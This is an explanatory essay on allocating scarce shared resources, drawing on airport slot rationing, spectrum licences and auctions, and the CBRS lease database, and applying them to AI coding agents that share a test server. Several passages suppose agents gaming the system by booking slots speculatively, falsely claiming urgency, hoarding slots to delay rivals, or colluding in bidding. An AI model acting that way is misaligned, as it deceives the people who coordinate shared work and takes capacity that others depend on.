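An airport catches up in the evening, but this queue grows by 24 changes every hour. After eight hours, 192 changes would be waiting, enough to keep the server busy for another 32 hours. The companies need more machines or a way to test several changes together, because a queueing rule alone can only determine whose work goes untested.

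If booking the server is free and first-come, first-served, an agent does best to reserve a slot when it starts a task, before it knows whether the change will be ready. If a third of the slots go to changes that aren't ready and nobody releases those slots, the server completes four sets of tests an hour instead of six. Agents that wait until they have finished to book will find the slots gone, and will learn to book early too.

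Ration-by-schedule avoids this race because airlines publish their timetables long before anyone knows the weather. Coding agents have no such timetable. The companies could draw one up from the agents' lists of planned tasks, but an agent could add a hundred invented tasks to its list in a few seconds, much more easily than an airline could invent flights.

Letting agents mark their changes as urgent doesn't help if they can do so without limit or penalty. Suppose that 3 of the 30 changes each hour are urgent. If agents mark only those three as urgent, the server can test them all and have three slots left. If every agent marks its change as urgent and the server picks six at random, each change has a 20% chance, so on average only 0.6 of the three urgent changes get tested. This can happen even if no agent lies, because each may know only its own user's deadline and sincerely think that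 its task is the most important.

A lottery removes the advantage of booking early but favors companies with more agents. With one ticket per agent, each company's ten agents win two of the six slots on average. If one company starts 20 more agents, it holds 30 of the 50 tickets and wins an average of 3.6 slots, while the other two companies fall to 1.2 each. If those two also add 20 agents each, every company is back to two slots, but all three now pay for agents whose main purpose is to hold tickets. Drone companies could also file extra flights to improve their odds, but they would eventually need drones to fly them.

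### Quotas

The companies could instead give each operator two slots an hour, however many agents it runs. An operator would then gain nothing by running extra agents or sending requests early. The server would need to identify which company each agent belongs to, and the agreement would have to treat a company and its subsidiaries as one operator.

Quotas also reduce the need for outsiders to judge urgency. Each company decides which of its own changes to test first, so exaggerating their urgency delays only its own work. Airlines similarly swap flights among their slots so that delays do the least damage. Ball and colleagues report that United Airlines estimated the new system saved it 11,000 minutes of delay, worth $3 million to $4 million, in the first month and a half.

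A rigid quota wastes capacity. If one company has nothing to test for an hour, a third of the slots go unused while the others wait. Compression would help. Suppose company A has a slot at 14:00 but its change won't be ready until 14:30. Company B takes the slot, and A gets B's slot at 14:40. A loses nothing by releasing its slot promptly, but if it kept the slot, it would have to wait for its next one. Compression alone doesn't stop a company from holding a slot it won't use, so an agent that neither uses nor releases a slot should lose a later one.

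Equal shares may also be wrong, for example if one company does most of the work on the library or has far more customers who depend on it. The companies can agree on different shares, but they should do so in advance, because during a shortage each will favour whichever formula gives it more slots.

### Priority with a cost

Some urgent changes should go first even if the company making them has used up its quota. The simplest safeguard is to count each one against the company's future slots. In ground delay programmes, the FAA exempts flights that are already in the air or come from distant airports, and other flights absorb the delay. Ball and colleagues found that at Boston in early 2001, these exemptions gave two airlines an average of 11 and 18 minutes more delay per flight than strict rationing by schedule would have. When they modelled counting exempt flights against each airline's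 share, the extra delay fell to 2 and 5 minutes.

On the test server, a company could have an urgent change tested immediately and give up its next slot in return. A company that falsely claimed urgency would then get its test sooner but gain no extra capacity. However, a company that fixed a flaw endangering all three would also lose its next slot, so it might leave the work to the others. The companies need an exception for such cases, and somebody has to check that it isn't abused.

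They could define a few priority categories in advance, such as a published security flaw or a bug that is charging customers the wrong amount, and audit some of the claims later. If a false claim gains one slot and the auditor checks one claim in ten, the penalty must be more than ten slots for cheaters to lose on average. Even if all 30 changes an hour claimed priority, one person could audit three of them in half an hour, at ten minutes each.

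Auditing works less well when only the company can see the reason for its request. An auditor can confirm that customers paid the wrong amount, but not that a secret product launch depends on a change, so private deadlines are better handled within each company's quota. The categories also need to stay narrow, because the three companies may approve one another's requests too readily in committee if each expects to make its own.

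### Fees

A fee discourages speculative bookings without requiring anyone to judge which ones are speculative. Suppose a test slot is worth $40 to an agent with a finished change. An agent that has just started, with a 25% chance of finishing in time, values the slot at $10, so it will book if booking is free. With a nonrefundable fee of $15, it will wait until its chance of finishing exceeds 37.5%. The companies could also refund the fee to agents that use their slots or release them in time, so that only agents that waste slots pay.

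A fixed fee can still be too low, leaving more buyers than slots, or so high that slots go unused. An auction would set the price through bidding, but airlines have rejected cash markets for landing slots during bad weather. Schummer and Vohra list several reasons, including the risks that smaller flights would lose out and that airlines would hold slots for profit instead of releasing them. Similarly, the smallest of the three companies might rarely be able to afford a test on a busy day, although it depends on the library as much as the others do. Fees may also fail to deter an agent with a large budget and an instruction to finish quickly, so they have to come out of a budget that the agent's operator watches.

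### Limiting the longest wait

Priorities and fees can both leave some work waiting indefinitely, as almost happened to the commercial pilot's deliveries in Alaska. One solution is to take past delays into account. Ball and colleagues tested two versions of this idea for flights that pass through congested airspace on the way to their destination. The first gave the most delayed flight the earliest slot it could use. The second went through the slots in order of time and gave each one to the eligible flight that would then have the longest total delay. Both filled every slot and produced an average delay of 30 minutes, but the most delayed fifth of flights waited an average of 103 minutes under the first and 50 under the second.

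The test server could likewise move a routine change up the queue as it waits. Waiting time should count only from when an agent submits a change that builds and passes a few quick checks on the agent's own machine. Otherwise, agents would submit empty changes in the morning to get a good place in the queue by the afternoon.

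## Exclusive licences, auctions and resale

Quotas and fees ration a scarce resource hour by hour, but spectrum regulators often allocate frequencies for years at a time. They sell one operator an *exclusive licence*, the right to transmit on stated frequencies in a stated area with protection from other users. The operator can then decide how to use the frequencies or whom to sell them to. This leaves the regulator with far fewer decisions to make, but the buyer has to know exactly what rights it is getting.

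### What a licence contains

A US mobile licence specifies a range of frequencies, an area and a term, usually 10 or 15 years with a good prospect of renewal. It limits the holder's transmission power, including how much energy may spill over the edges of the area and the band. In return, the holder is protected from harmful interference. The holder can sell or lease these rights, although under the law nobody owns the spectrum itself.

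Older licences gave the holder much less choice. *Governing complex externalities* (Hazlett, Palida and Weiss, 2023) describes how a US television licence in 1970 fixed the service, the technical format (which dated from 1941), the business model, the antenna's site and height, and the maximum power. The owner could sell the station but could not use its 6 megahertz for telephones. Most FCC licences still restrict the holder in this way, but flexible licences, which let the holder choose the technology and service, accounted for nearly 96% of the money bid in FCC auctions from 1994 to 2022.

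### Coase's argument for tradable rights

In 1959, Ronald Coase asked why a commission, rather than prices, should decide whether the police, a taxi service or a broadcaster got a frequency. In a passage that opens the Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023), he suggests that prices would be especially useful because the possible uses are so varied. Suppose a taxi firm earns $50,000 a year from a frequency that would earn a delivery company $80,000. If the taxi firm is allowed to sell, any yearly price between those figures makes both better off, and the frequency ends up with the delivery company whoever held it first. The regulator has to define the right but does not need to know either figure.

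Coase reasoned about interference in the same way, using examples such as a confectioner whose machinery disturbed a doctor next door. Silencing the machines would harm the confectioner, just as the noise harmed the doctor. Once the law assigns the right to one of them, they can look for the cheapest solution, such as soundproofing that the doctor pays for. *Unlocking Spectrum Value through Improved Allocation, Assignment, and Adjudication of Spectrum Rights* (De Vries and Weiser, 2014) applies this to radio. A transmitter can disturb a receiver, but a cheap receiver that picks up signals from outside its own band also does harm, because transmitters in the neighbouring band have to reduce their power to protect it.

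The main objection is that bargaining may be impractical. Coase himself conceded that trades among large numbers of people could be so slow as to be practically impossible. H. H. Goldin, an FCC official, built on this concession in 1965. He argued that radio signals can interfere hundreds of miles away, and that a market would have to include hundreds of licensees and millions of consumers. Coase answered that complexity is a problem for regulators too, since a commission also has to work out who harms whom and has no special knowledge of what each use is worth.

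Vague rights and scattered holders can block a deal. LightSquared planned a mobile network in the band next to GPS. Its supporters put the benefit to consumers at $120 billion, and opponents put the cost to aviation at $70 billion or more. On those figures there was room for a bargain, at least with aviation. But no rule set how much of a neighbour's signal a GPS receiver should tolerate, and nobody could negotiate for all GPS users. The FCC refused to allow the network, and LightSquared filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

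A large number of licences does not always prevent trade. In a 2006 auction, 104 bidders won 1,087 licences, and the holders then traded extensively. De Vries and Weiser attribute this to the layout, because each licence bordered only a few others and most negotiations involved few parties. Trade is much harder in the band from 2,050 to 2,110 megahertz, which has 10,800 licences for eight types of service. For such bands they propose *band agents*, who could negotiate for all the holders and bind them to the result, so that one holder could not block a deal. A band agent would still have to divide the proceeds among winners and losers in the group.

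### Fixing the level of harm in advance

To make rights less vague, de Vries and Weiser propose a *harm claim threshold*, a signal level the regulator publishes in advance. A licensee could claim harmful interference only if its neighbours' signals exceeded that level at more than a small stated share of places and times. Suppose the share is 5% and engineers take 200 measurements. The claim can go ahead if 15 of them (7.5%) are above the level, but it fails if only 8 (4%) are, even if some customers have lost calls.

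The licensee has to deal with interference below the threshold itself. It can buy receivers with better filters, add transmitters to strengthen its own signal, or put up with occasional poor reception. A neighbour that wants to transmit at higher power can pay the licensee to accept a higher threshold, and the FCC would only record the change. To protect existing users, the regulator could start with a threshold their equipment already tolerates and announce later increases well in advance.

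Without such a rule, disputes tend to be settled in favour of the worst equipment. When the FCC planned licences for low-power local FM stations, existing broadcasters argued that the test should be whether even one listener with the poorest receiver on sale would suffer any interference, and their view prevailed.

Nobody had tried harm claim thresholds when de Vries and Weiser wrote, so their evidence is indirect. In 2012, AT&T and the satellite radio company Sirius XM reached a compromise based on stated power levels at the ground, after earlier talks among about half a dozen parties had failed. AT&T also bought out licensees that the compromise harmed. Harm claim thresholds suit GPS less well, because the people who own the receivers hold no licence. For such receivers, de Vries and Weiser suggest that manufacturers certify that the devices work at the published level.

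### The simultaneous ascending auction

A regulator also has to choose who first holds each licence. When the FCC licensed the first cellular networks, it awarded one of the two licences in each area by lottery. Some winners were groups of investors who planned only to resell their licences, according to *Automating Spectrum Sharing from the Ground Up* (Lehr, Berry and colleagues, 2024). The licences ended up with much the same companies that would have won an auction, but the investors made money from the resale that could have gone to the public.

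Congress authorised auctions in 1993, and the economists Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson led the design of a new format, the *simultaneous ascending auction*. Teytelboym et al. (2021), in *Discovering Auctions*, describe how it sells many licences at once:

1. In each round, bidders submit sealed bids on the licences they want.
2. The auctioneer publishes the bids and identifies the highest one on each licence, called the standing high bid.
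3. In the next round, anyone who wants to replace a standing high bid must exceed it by at least a set increment.
4. An activity rule limits how many licences a company may bid for in later rounds, depending on how many it bid for earlier. Companies therefore can't sit back and watch the others reveal their plans.
5. The auction ends when a round brings no new bids on any licence. The standing high bidders win.

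When all the licences are open for bidding at once, a company can switch to a similar licence if one becomes expensive. If the auctioneer sold them one after another, a company bidding for Boston would not know what New York was going to cost. Similar licences sold for similar prices in the early FCC auctions. The first of these auctions, for paging services in July 1994, raised $617 million, and a later version of the format raised more than $81 billion in early 2021.

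Bidders who want several licences have a reason to bid for fewer. Suppose two companies compete for two identical licences, each worth $10 million to either company. If both companies bid for both licences, they push the price of each up to $10 million and make no profit. If each company bids for only one from the start, the auction ends while prices are close to zero.

### Winning only part of a package

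The auction works best when bidders regard licences as alternatives. It can go wrong when a licence is valuable only alongside another, as in this example with three bidders.

| Bidder | Value of licence 1 alone | Value of licence 2 alone | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The best outcome gives licence 1 to B and licence 2 to C, for a total value of 11. But suppose A bids for both and prices rise in tiny steps. B drops out at 4, which leaves A with the standing high bid on licence 1. When licence 2 reaches 6, A's bids total 10, which is all the pair is worth to it. If A stops there, it pays 4 for a licence it can't use. If it continues, C drops out at 7 and A pays 11 for the pair, a loss of 1. A therefore loses less by continuing, and it wins both licences even though they are worth more to B and C.

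Economists call this the *exposure problem*. A bidder that foresees it may stay out, which happens to be the right result here. But if licence 2 were worth only 5 to C, A should win, since 10 is more than 4 plus 5, and the same caution would keep it out. Software bidders face the same problem. *Self-Confirming Price Prediction for Bidding in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions* (2012) notes that auction theory gives them little guidance. *Bidding efficiently in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions with incomplete information* (2024) says they must also allow for limited budgets, the effect of their own bids on prices, and the risk of losing eligibility under the activity rule.

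*Package bidding* removes A's risk by letting it bid 10 on the condition that it wins the pair. The auctioneer accepts the compatible bids with the highest total. B's 4 and C's 7 add up to 11, which is more than A's 10, so A loses and pays nothing.

This protection makes the auction more complicated. Two licences form three possible packages, ten form 1,023 and twenty form more than a million, so finding the best combination of bids can become very hard even for a computer. Small bidders also depend on one another. If A has bid 9 for a pair of licences, B has bid 3 for one of them and C has bid 5 for the other, then B and C can win if one of them raises its bid by a little over 1. Each would prefer the other to pay the extra, and both may lose while they wait.

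Prices are awkward too. The well-known Vickrey auction charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because of its presence. Without B, A would win and the others would get a total value of 10. With B, they get 7, so B pays the difference, 3. By the same reasoning, C pays 6. The seller collects 9, although A offered 10 and won nothing.

A regulator can avoid some of this by selling licences only in ready-made bundles. But two licences that one company needs together may be alternatives for another.

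### Moving television channels to mobile phones

An auction of new licences doesn't help when someone already occupies the frequencies. By the 2010s, many Americans watched television by cable, while mobile companies wanted more spectrum for data. The FCC's incentive auction of 2016–17 linked two sales. In one, the agency offered broadcasters a falling price to give up their channels, and stations dropped out when the offer became too low. In the other, mobile companies bid rising prices for the frequencies the stations would give up. The FCC first aimed to clear 126 megahertz, but the mobile companies' bids did not cover what the stations wanted, so it reduced the target three times.

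The auction cleared 84 megahertz, for which mobile companies bid about $19.8 billion. Hazlett and colleagues put payments to broadcasters and relocation costs at a total of $12.8 billion. Prices alone could not have cleared the band, because a single station in the middle of it could have held out for a very large payment. The FCC therefore kept the power to move the remaining stations to other channels.

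Spectrum also has to change hands after an auction, because the best use of a frequency may be different ten years later. Lehr and colleagues argue that without an efficient resale market, auctions of long licences are not much better than lotteries at keeping spectrum with the right users. To make small trades cheaper, they are developing contracts based on machine-readable descriptions of what each radio transmits and what it needs. Software could then check whether two uses are compatible before the parties agree a price.

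### Evidence on flexible licences

Hazlett and colleagues compare two periods of mobile telephony in the United States. From 1946 to 1978, licences were narrow, and car telephone services had only about 143,000 users by the end of 1977. From 1983 to 2015, licences became increasingly flexible, and subscriptions grew until they outnumbered the population. Carriers added text messages, data and video without asking the FCC. When Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, it needed an agreement with AT&T but no new spectrum decision from the FCC.

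This comparison can't show how much of the growth came from the licences, because technology also improved greatly and the FCC released far more spectrum. The car telephones had about 2.5 megahertz, whereas mobile networks had 547 megahertz by 2010. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion Hazlett and colleagues draw, that private rights in spectrum did not lead to the breakdown that the Supreme Court and many officials had thought inevitable.

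Much of the coordination happens inside companies. Each carrier tests devices, sets protocols and rations capacity among its customers, acting as what Hazlett and colleagues call "a sort of mini-FCC". Exclusive licences therefore replace one central coordinator with several that compete for customers. Renting each company separate machines and letting it manage its own agents has a similar effect.

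### Selling capacity to agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes markets in which agents would bid on their users' behalf for computing power, data and places in a queue. The three companies that share a payments library could start with a simpler market, in which they sell each other slots on the test server. Each has a quota of two slots an hour. A company that values its next test at $20 can sell its slot for $40 to one that values its own at $60, and each gains $20. Unlike a swap, a sale works even when the buyer has no later slot to give in return.

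A version of the harm claim threshold would suit the bank's trial interface. The companies could agree that one of them may complain only if more than 1% of its requests in an hour wait longer than two seconds. A company would then be responsible for its own agents if they fail after waiting half a second, just as a radio operator is responsible for radios with poor filters. A company planning a heavy test could pay the other two to accept slower service for an afternoon.

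Agents also face the exposure problem. A test of a new payment method might need a slot on the server and 200 requests a minute from the bank's allowance at the same time. An agent that buys the slot first may find the allowance gone. Package bids are manageable with three companies and two resources, but with fifty resources and a choice of start times, the market would probably have to offer a few standard bundles instead.

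Software can exchange offers much faster than lawyers can, so agents may reduce the bargaining costs that worried Goldin. But speed does not resolve disagreements between agents about who has which right, or remove the temptation to hold out for a better price.

### How AI bidders behave

Markets also depend on sensible bidding. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so agents can simply bid what a slot is worth to them. If a slot is worth $40 to an agent, bidding less might lose it at a price below $40, and bidding more might mean paying over $40. In *BLAST*, Abognah and Basir (2026) had AI agents trade spectrum tokens, each giving the right to use a frequency band in one area for a limited time. The second-price auction did best of the three formats they tried, but captured at most 71% of the possible gains.

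Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, tested five models in seven auction settings. The one reasoning model, GPT-5-mini, bid almost exactly the theoretically optimal amount when each bidder knew what the item was worth to it. Most of the other models that strayed from their true value in second-price auctions bid too little, whereas people tend to bid too much. All five models suffered from the *winner's curse*. When an item is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows how much, the winner is usually the bidder that overestimated its value most. Agents that buy computing power to resell could make this mistake.

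The closing rule affected when bids came. In a marketplace modelled on eBay, when the deadline was fixed, 63% of the decisive bids came in the last period, compared with only 7% when late bids extended the auction. This supports ending an auction among AI agents as the FCC does, only after bidding has stopped.

Open haggling suits agents less well. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak et al., 2026) repeated a classic 1962 experiment with 11 AI buyers and 11 AI sellers, each of which knew only its own limit price. Six trades at about $2 would have captured all the possible gains. In each of five rounds, markets of GPT-5.4 agents averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades and captured between 36% and 67% of the gains. The agents often improved their offers a cent at a time without ever closing the gap. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini captured more, 79% to 91%, but its prices in the last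 round were still about three times as scattered as those of the human traders in 1962. Such haggling is especially risky for a test slot, which is worthless once its start time has passed, so sealed bids or a posted price would be safer.

Auctions can also divide work within a single system. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), agents that competed in a series of auctions solved mathematics problems more accurately than a system in which a model assigned the work, at a similar cost. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes agents that bid virtual money for the next step of a shared task and earn more if their work helps to complete it. The designers of these systems control both the market and the agents, so the results are weak evidence about agents that serve rival companies.

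### Unequal budgets

An auction gives a slot to the highest bidder, who may simply be the richest. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency. They borrow a fairness test from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined an auction among people with equal funds. By his test, the result is fair if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents might still bid better or get more out of what they buy, and that people without agents would have no voice in the market.

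For the test server, each company could receive 100 credits a day. As with quotas, the allowance should not depend on how many agents a company runs. Credits are more flexible than a quota because a small company can save them for the week of an important release. But they should expire, or a company with a thousand saved credits could buy the server for days. If companies can buy credits with money, the richest will soon have the most again.

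### Hoarding and market power

A bidder may want a resource mainly to keep it from someone else. Westling (2026), in *The Invisible Infrastructure*, notes that the value of a mobile licence may depend partly on what a rival could do with it. Suppose a test slot is worth $60 to company B and only $20 to company A, but A would gain another $70 from delaying B's release. A can bid up to $90 and win. If unused slots must return to the pool, A can keep its slot by running a pointless test. A limit on how many slots one company may hold is harder to evade, though agents that bid against each other repeatedly might also collude.

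There is little experimental evidence so far on how concentrated such markets would become. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), the two most successful models each took about 15% of the work, but a capacity limit of three jobs, with 16 on offer in each round, probably kept them from taking much more. *Diagon* (2026) proposes metrics that a market operator could monitor, including inequality in the agents' final balances and the concentration of completed contracts.

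Auctions also undervalue uses that benefit many people a little each. Westling gives the examples of weather satellites and Wi-Fi, and the legal scholar Yochai Benkler has questioned whether much of the spectrum needs exclusive owners. On the test server, a security fix might be worth $30 to each of the three companies, or $90 in total, but a company that bids $50 to test its own new feature would still outbid any one of them acting alone. The companies would have to bid jointly for such fixes or keep some slots out of the market.

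### Resources with no clear unit

Buyers need a unit that they can describe, measure and compare. An hour on a stated type of machine works well. A request to an interface works less well, because one request may fetch a single record and another a million. Priority is worse still, because it is worth nothing if everyone buys it. The seller should instead offer a definite slot, such as 14:00 to 14:20.

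Human attention can be measured in minutes, but a buyer can't easily tell how carefully a maintainer has read a change. A price could at least reduce the number of questions. In *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025), agents had to bid for the right to speak, and they spoke less with a total budget of 100,000 tokens than with a million.

Exclusive rights to edit code are the hardest to sell. A company could buy the sole right to edit a function for a day, but a bad edit would harm every part of the program that calls the function. If 40 parts call it, the buyer may have to negotiate with all their owners, as in a crowded radio band. The maintainers could act as the band agent and negotiate for everyone.

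Automated tests could serve as the harm claim threshold. A company whose invoice page needs prices in dollars would publish a test that fails if the function supplying them returns anything else. It could then object to any change that fails the test, or accept payment for rewriting its page. If it had not published a test, it would have to pay for the repair, which gives it a reason to write one.

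## Short-lived radio permissions issued by a database

Exclusive licences work badly when the most important user needs the frequencies only some of the time. US Navy ships use radar at around 3.5 gigahertz, mostly near the coasts, and the Navy doesn't announce where they will be. Letting other people transmit freely would disrupt the radar, but a permanent ban would leave the frequencies idle in most places on most days. The *Citizens Broadband Radio Service* deals with this through permissions that last minutes or hours. Each one works as a *lease*, a permission that lapses after a short time unless the coordinator renews it. (Radio companies also use the word for renting out a licence, which is a different arrangement.)

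### Three tiers in one band

The service covers 150 megahertz, from 3,550 to 3,700. The FCC's rules, in eCFR's *Part 96—Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (2015), rank the service's users in three tiers. *Incumbents*, existing users whose operations newcomers must protect, come first and include military radars and some satellite ground stations. Companies with *priority access licences* come second. Each licence covers 10 megahertz in one county for ten years, and the FCC auctioned them in 2020 for $4.6 billion. Everyone else may use whatever is left without buying a licence, but they get no protection, even from one another.

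A priority licence guarantees the width of a channel but not particular frequencies, so the coordinator can move the holder to other frequencies when radar appears. The licence protects its holder only around base stations that are in use, and a station that has been out of contact for seven days no longer counts. General users can operate in the rest of the county. A company therefore can't keep its rivals off a frequency just by buying the licence.

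The coordinator is a *spectrum access system*, an automated database that a company runs with the FCC's approval. Several companies offer one, and they must exchange enough data to avoid conflicting assignments.

### How a base station gets and keeps permission

Suppose a factory near the naval base at Norfolk, Virginia, installs a base station for its own wireless network. Wireless Innovation Forum's *SAS to CBSD Technical Specification*, an industry protocol from 2016 that later versions have updated, sets out the exchange with the database:

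1. **Registration.** The station reports its owner, model, location and antenna height. The database checks that the FCC has certified the model.
2. **Inquiry.** The station may ask which channels are free. The answer doesn't reserve anything.
3. **Grant.** The station requests a range of frequencies and a maximum power. The database accepts, or refuses and perhaps suggests an alternative. The station still can't transmit.
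4. **Heartbeat.** The station asks to start transmitting, and the reply says when that permission will expire. The station has to ask again before then.
5. **Suspension or termination.** Instead of renewing, the database can suspend the grant, and the station then stays silent but keeps asking until it may resume. If the database terminates the grant, the station needs a new one.
6. **Release.** A station that no longer needs its grant stops transmitting and gives it up.

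The station starts every exchange, so the database has to wait for the next heartbeat to notify it that a ship has arrived. Under FCC rules, the database has 300 seconds after a report of radar to get stations off the channel, and each station has 60 seconds to obey an instruction. In areas where radar may appear, Google's database grants permission for four minutes at a time and suggests a heartbeat every 60 seconds, according to Google Cloud's *SAS*. The table shows what happens when radar appears if the factory's station is online, and if it has just lost its internet connection.

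| Time | Station online | Station offline since 10:00:05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Gets permission until 10:04:00 | Gets permission until 10:04:00 |
| 10:00:10 | A sensor reports radar to the database | A sensor reports radar to the database |
| 10:01:00 | Asks to renew; the database suspends its grant at once | Can't reach the database |
| 10:02:00 | Must be silent by now | Is still transmitting |
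| 10:04:00 | Stays silent | Its permission expires |
| 10:05:00 | Stays silent | Must be silent by now |

The offline station stops transmitting within the 300 seconds, even though it receives no message about the ship, because its permission lasts at most four minutes and it then has at most one minute to switch off.

The drawback is that stations must stop transmitting when their internet connection fails, even if they pose no risk of interference. In September 2023, NTIA, the agency that manages the federal government's own use of spectrum, allowed databases to extend the period from 300 seconds to up to 24 hours (NTIA, 2023). RCR Wireless explains that this applies to stations outside the areas where they may have to make way for radar. Google chose six hours, with a heartbeat every 30 minutes.

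Phones and other devices that connect to a base station have no contact with the database. They may transmit only while they can receive an authorisation signal from the station, and must obey its instructions within 10 seconds.

### How sensors report radar

Private companies run networks of coastal sensors that detect radar and alert the databases. The rules forbid any connection between the sensors and military systems, and neither the sensors nor the databases may keep more information about ships' movements than necessary. The Navy doesn't have to file plans or take part. The alerts show only that a priority user is using certain frequencies in a certain stretch of sea.

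The sensors also need protection, because a nearby base station could drown out the radar signals they detect. *CBRS Incumbent Protections and Encumbrances Overview* (Clegg, Gibson and colleagues, 2020) reports that databases must consider low-power stations within 40 kilometres of a sensor and high-power ones within 80.

If a sensor fails, the database has to assume that radar may be present. Before Hurricane Idalia in 2023, a petitioner warned the FCC that power cuts could outlast the sensors' one-to-two-day batteries and trigger radar protection affecting hundreds of base stations (FCC, 2023). The FCC granted a conditional waiver.

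Some military sites use a calendar instead. The Defense Department enters the times when it will use the band, and the system passes them to the databases automatically, according to TLP's *FCC Releases PN on 3.5 GHz New Federal Portal System* (2023).

### Adding up interference from many transmitters

A receiver picks up the sum of all the signals that reach it, so a database can't approve each base station in isolation. In a priority licensee's protected area, the combined signal from other stations on its channel must average no more than about ten trillionths of a watt (−80 dBm) across 10 megahertz. If ten stations each deliver one trillionth of a watt to the same street corner, they reach the limit, and an eleventh signal of the same strength would exceed it.

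The database predicts each signal from the station's location, height and power. For radar, it may have to count low-power stations up to 150 kilometres away and high-power ones more than 450 kilometres away. Predictions over such distances are uncertain, so the standard method simulates the total signal many times and requires at least 95% of the simulated totals to be within the limit.

When radar appears, the database checks a list of stations that must leave the channel. Suppose the interference limit is 100 units and eight stations contribute 40, 25, 15, 10, 10, 5, 5 and 5, for a total of 115. Moving the strongest station is enough, whereas starting with the weakest would mean moving three. The stations may have registered with competing databases, so the databases have to share their records and use the same method.

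The parties can agree to different limits. A satellite operator may accept more interference from a particular base station, perhaps in return for payment, and the databases then enforce the agreement. Priority licensees must also tolerate signals from neighbouring channels up to a published level. This rule is close to the harm claim threshold that de Vries and Weiser proposed, though it applies only within this band.

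### Databases for Wi-Fi and empty television channels

In 2020, the FCC opened the 6 gigahertz band to Wi-Fi. Low-power indoor routers need no permission, but more powerful ones, including those used outdoors, must consult an *automated frequency coordination* system. The main incumbents are fixed microwave links that utilities and telephone companies use, and the FCC's licence records show where they are. A router reports its location, receives a list of frequencies and power limits, and must check again once a day. The system needs no sensors because the links don't move. It may offer many routers the same frequencies, and it assesses each router separately because the FCC decided that their combined interference didn't need calculating.

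The idea came from databases of *white spaces*, television channels that no local station uses. The FCC approved the use of white spaces in 2008, and the first US database opened in early 2012. It worked much like the 6 gigahertz system, and the original rules required devices to check it daily. But three years later, the databases listed only hundreds of devices.

The main problem was probably commercial. Empty channels were plentiful in rural areas but scarce in big cities, where the customers were, so manufacturers had little reason to make cheap equipment. The FCC was also planning the incentive auction, which would shrink the television band by an unknown amount. The Citizens Broadband Radio Service could use the same technology as ordinary mobile networks, so its users could buy equipment from established suppliers.

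Some of the white-space records were also unreliable. In 2015, the National Association of Broadcasters complained to the FCC about false entries, including wrong locations. Installers could type in a location by hand, and if they entered the wrong city, the database would protect viewers there instead of those near the transmitter.

These systems suggest that a permission should last only as long as the protected use is likely to stay the same. A daily check is enough for microwave links, which can stay in place for years, but a ship can come within range in minutes, so protecting it requires more frequent checks.

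### Use, interference and over-cautious protection

The number of active base stations in the Citizens Broadband Radio Service about tripled between April 2021 and July 2024, to 400,403, according to Boulware and Romaniello's *An Analysis of Aggregate CBRS SAS Data*. Growth then nearly stopped for a while, and the Wireless Innovation Forum (2025) counted 401,257 in March 2025. *CBRS in 2026*, the Technology Policy Institute's account of an expert panel, reports more than 430,000.

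As of July 2026, 96.3% of these radios used the free bottom tier, according to *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says* (Neenan, 2026). The tier's share of traffic may differ, because this figure counts busy and idle radios equally. The database operators have better information on coverage but haven't published it. Priority licensees also have until 2030 to show that they provide substantial service.

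The cable industry's representative told the panel that no interference with the Navy had been reported. But her industry's members use the band, and the Navy might not publicise a problem. Her remark also didn't cover interference between general users, which the rules allow. Still, if naval radar had suffered serious and repeated harm, the government would probably have tightened the rules, and it has relaxed them instead.

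The original protection was too cautious because the databases relied on predictions that overestimated how far signals would carry. They silenced base stations that were unlikely to disturb any ship. In 2024, officials approved a more accurate model. The Wireless Innovation Forum's *Evolution of CBRS* (2024) estimates that this lifted radar restrictions on low indoor stations in areas with about 40 million people, and on high-power outdoor stations more than 6 metres up in areas with over 70 million. Texas alone gained access for more than 9.2 million people, according to RCR Wireless' *CBRS sharing system to be tweaked, enable more uninterrupted spectrum access*. Such errors can last for years because silencing a base station unnecessarily causes no accident that would prompt an investigation.

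Uncertainty about sharing may also have lowered what companies would pay. Bidders paid 22 cents per megahertz per person covered, compared with 73 to 74 cents in the neighbouring 3.45 gigahertz band. Paroma Sanyal, an economist on the panel, attributes the gap more to doubts about the interference rules and how the two lower tiers would affect each other than to sharing itself.

The band's future is unsettled. The FCC (2024) proposed rule changes in August 2024 but had issued no order by the time of the panel, where an FCC official said the agency had more immediate goals. Broadband Breakfast (2026) reports that a July 2025 budget law requires the government to auction 800 megahertz of spectrum and doesn't exempt this band. Large mobile carriers also want much higher power limits. They say a new auction could raise tens of billions of dollars, according to a critic in the Washington Examiner's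 *Don't let big carriers wreck America's most innovative spectrum band* (2026).

Current users object that stronger signals would drown out theirs. A study funded by a group that supports the present rules found that raising the power of even a few base stations would cause significant interference (described in Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponent Studies*). US senators Lujan and Fischer (2026) told the FCC that rural internet providers and Tribes depend on the band. A rule change can end general users' access even if the database works perfectly, and they have no licence to sell.

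### Leases for AI agents

An AI agent may be unreachable because it has crashed, it is ignoring messages, or its operator's network is down, so a coordinator can't be sure that a stop order will arrive. If the agent's authority lapses every minute, the coordinator only has to refuse the next renewal.

Leases also end the claims of agents that stop working. An agent that claims a function in the shared payments library and then crashes could block that function until somebody notices. With a ten-minute lease, the function becomes available again within ten minutes.

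A shorter lease lets the coordinator stop an agent sooner but requires more renewals. If 100,000 agents each renew once a minute, the coordinator has to handle about 1,667 renewals a second, and an agent whose authority it withdraws may continue for up to a minute. The last column of the table assumes an agent that sends 30 requests a second, like the background programs in Anthropic's job-queue test.

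| Length of lease | Renewals per second for 100,000 agents | Requests a revoked agent could still send |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10,000 | 300 |
| 1 minute | 1,667 | 1,800 |
| 5 minutes | 333 | 9,000 |
| 1 hour | 28 | 108,000 |

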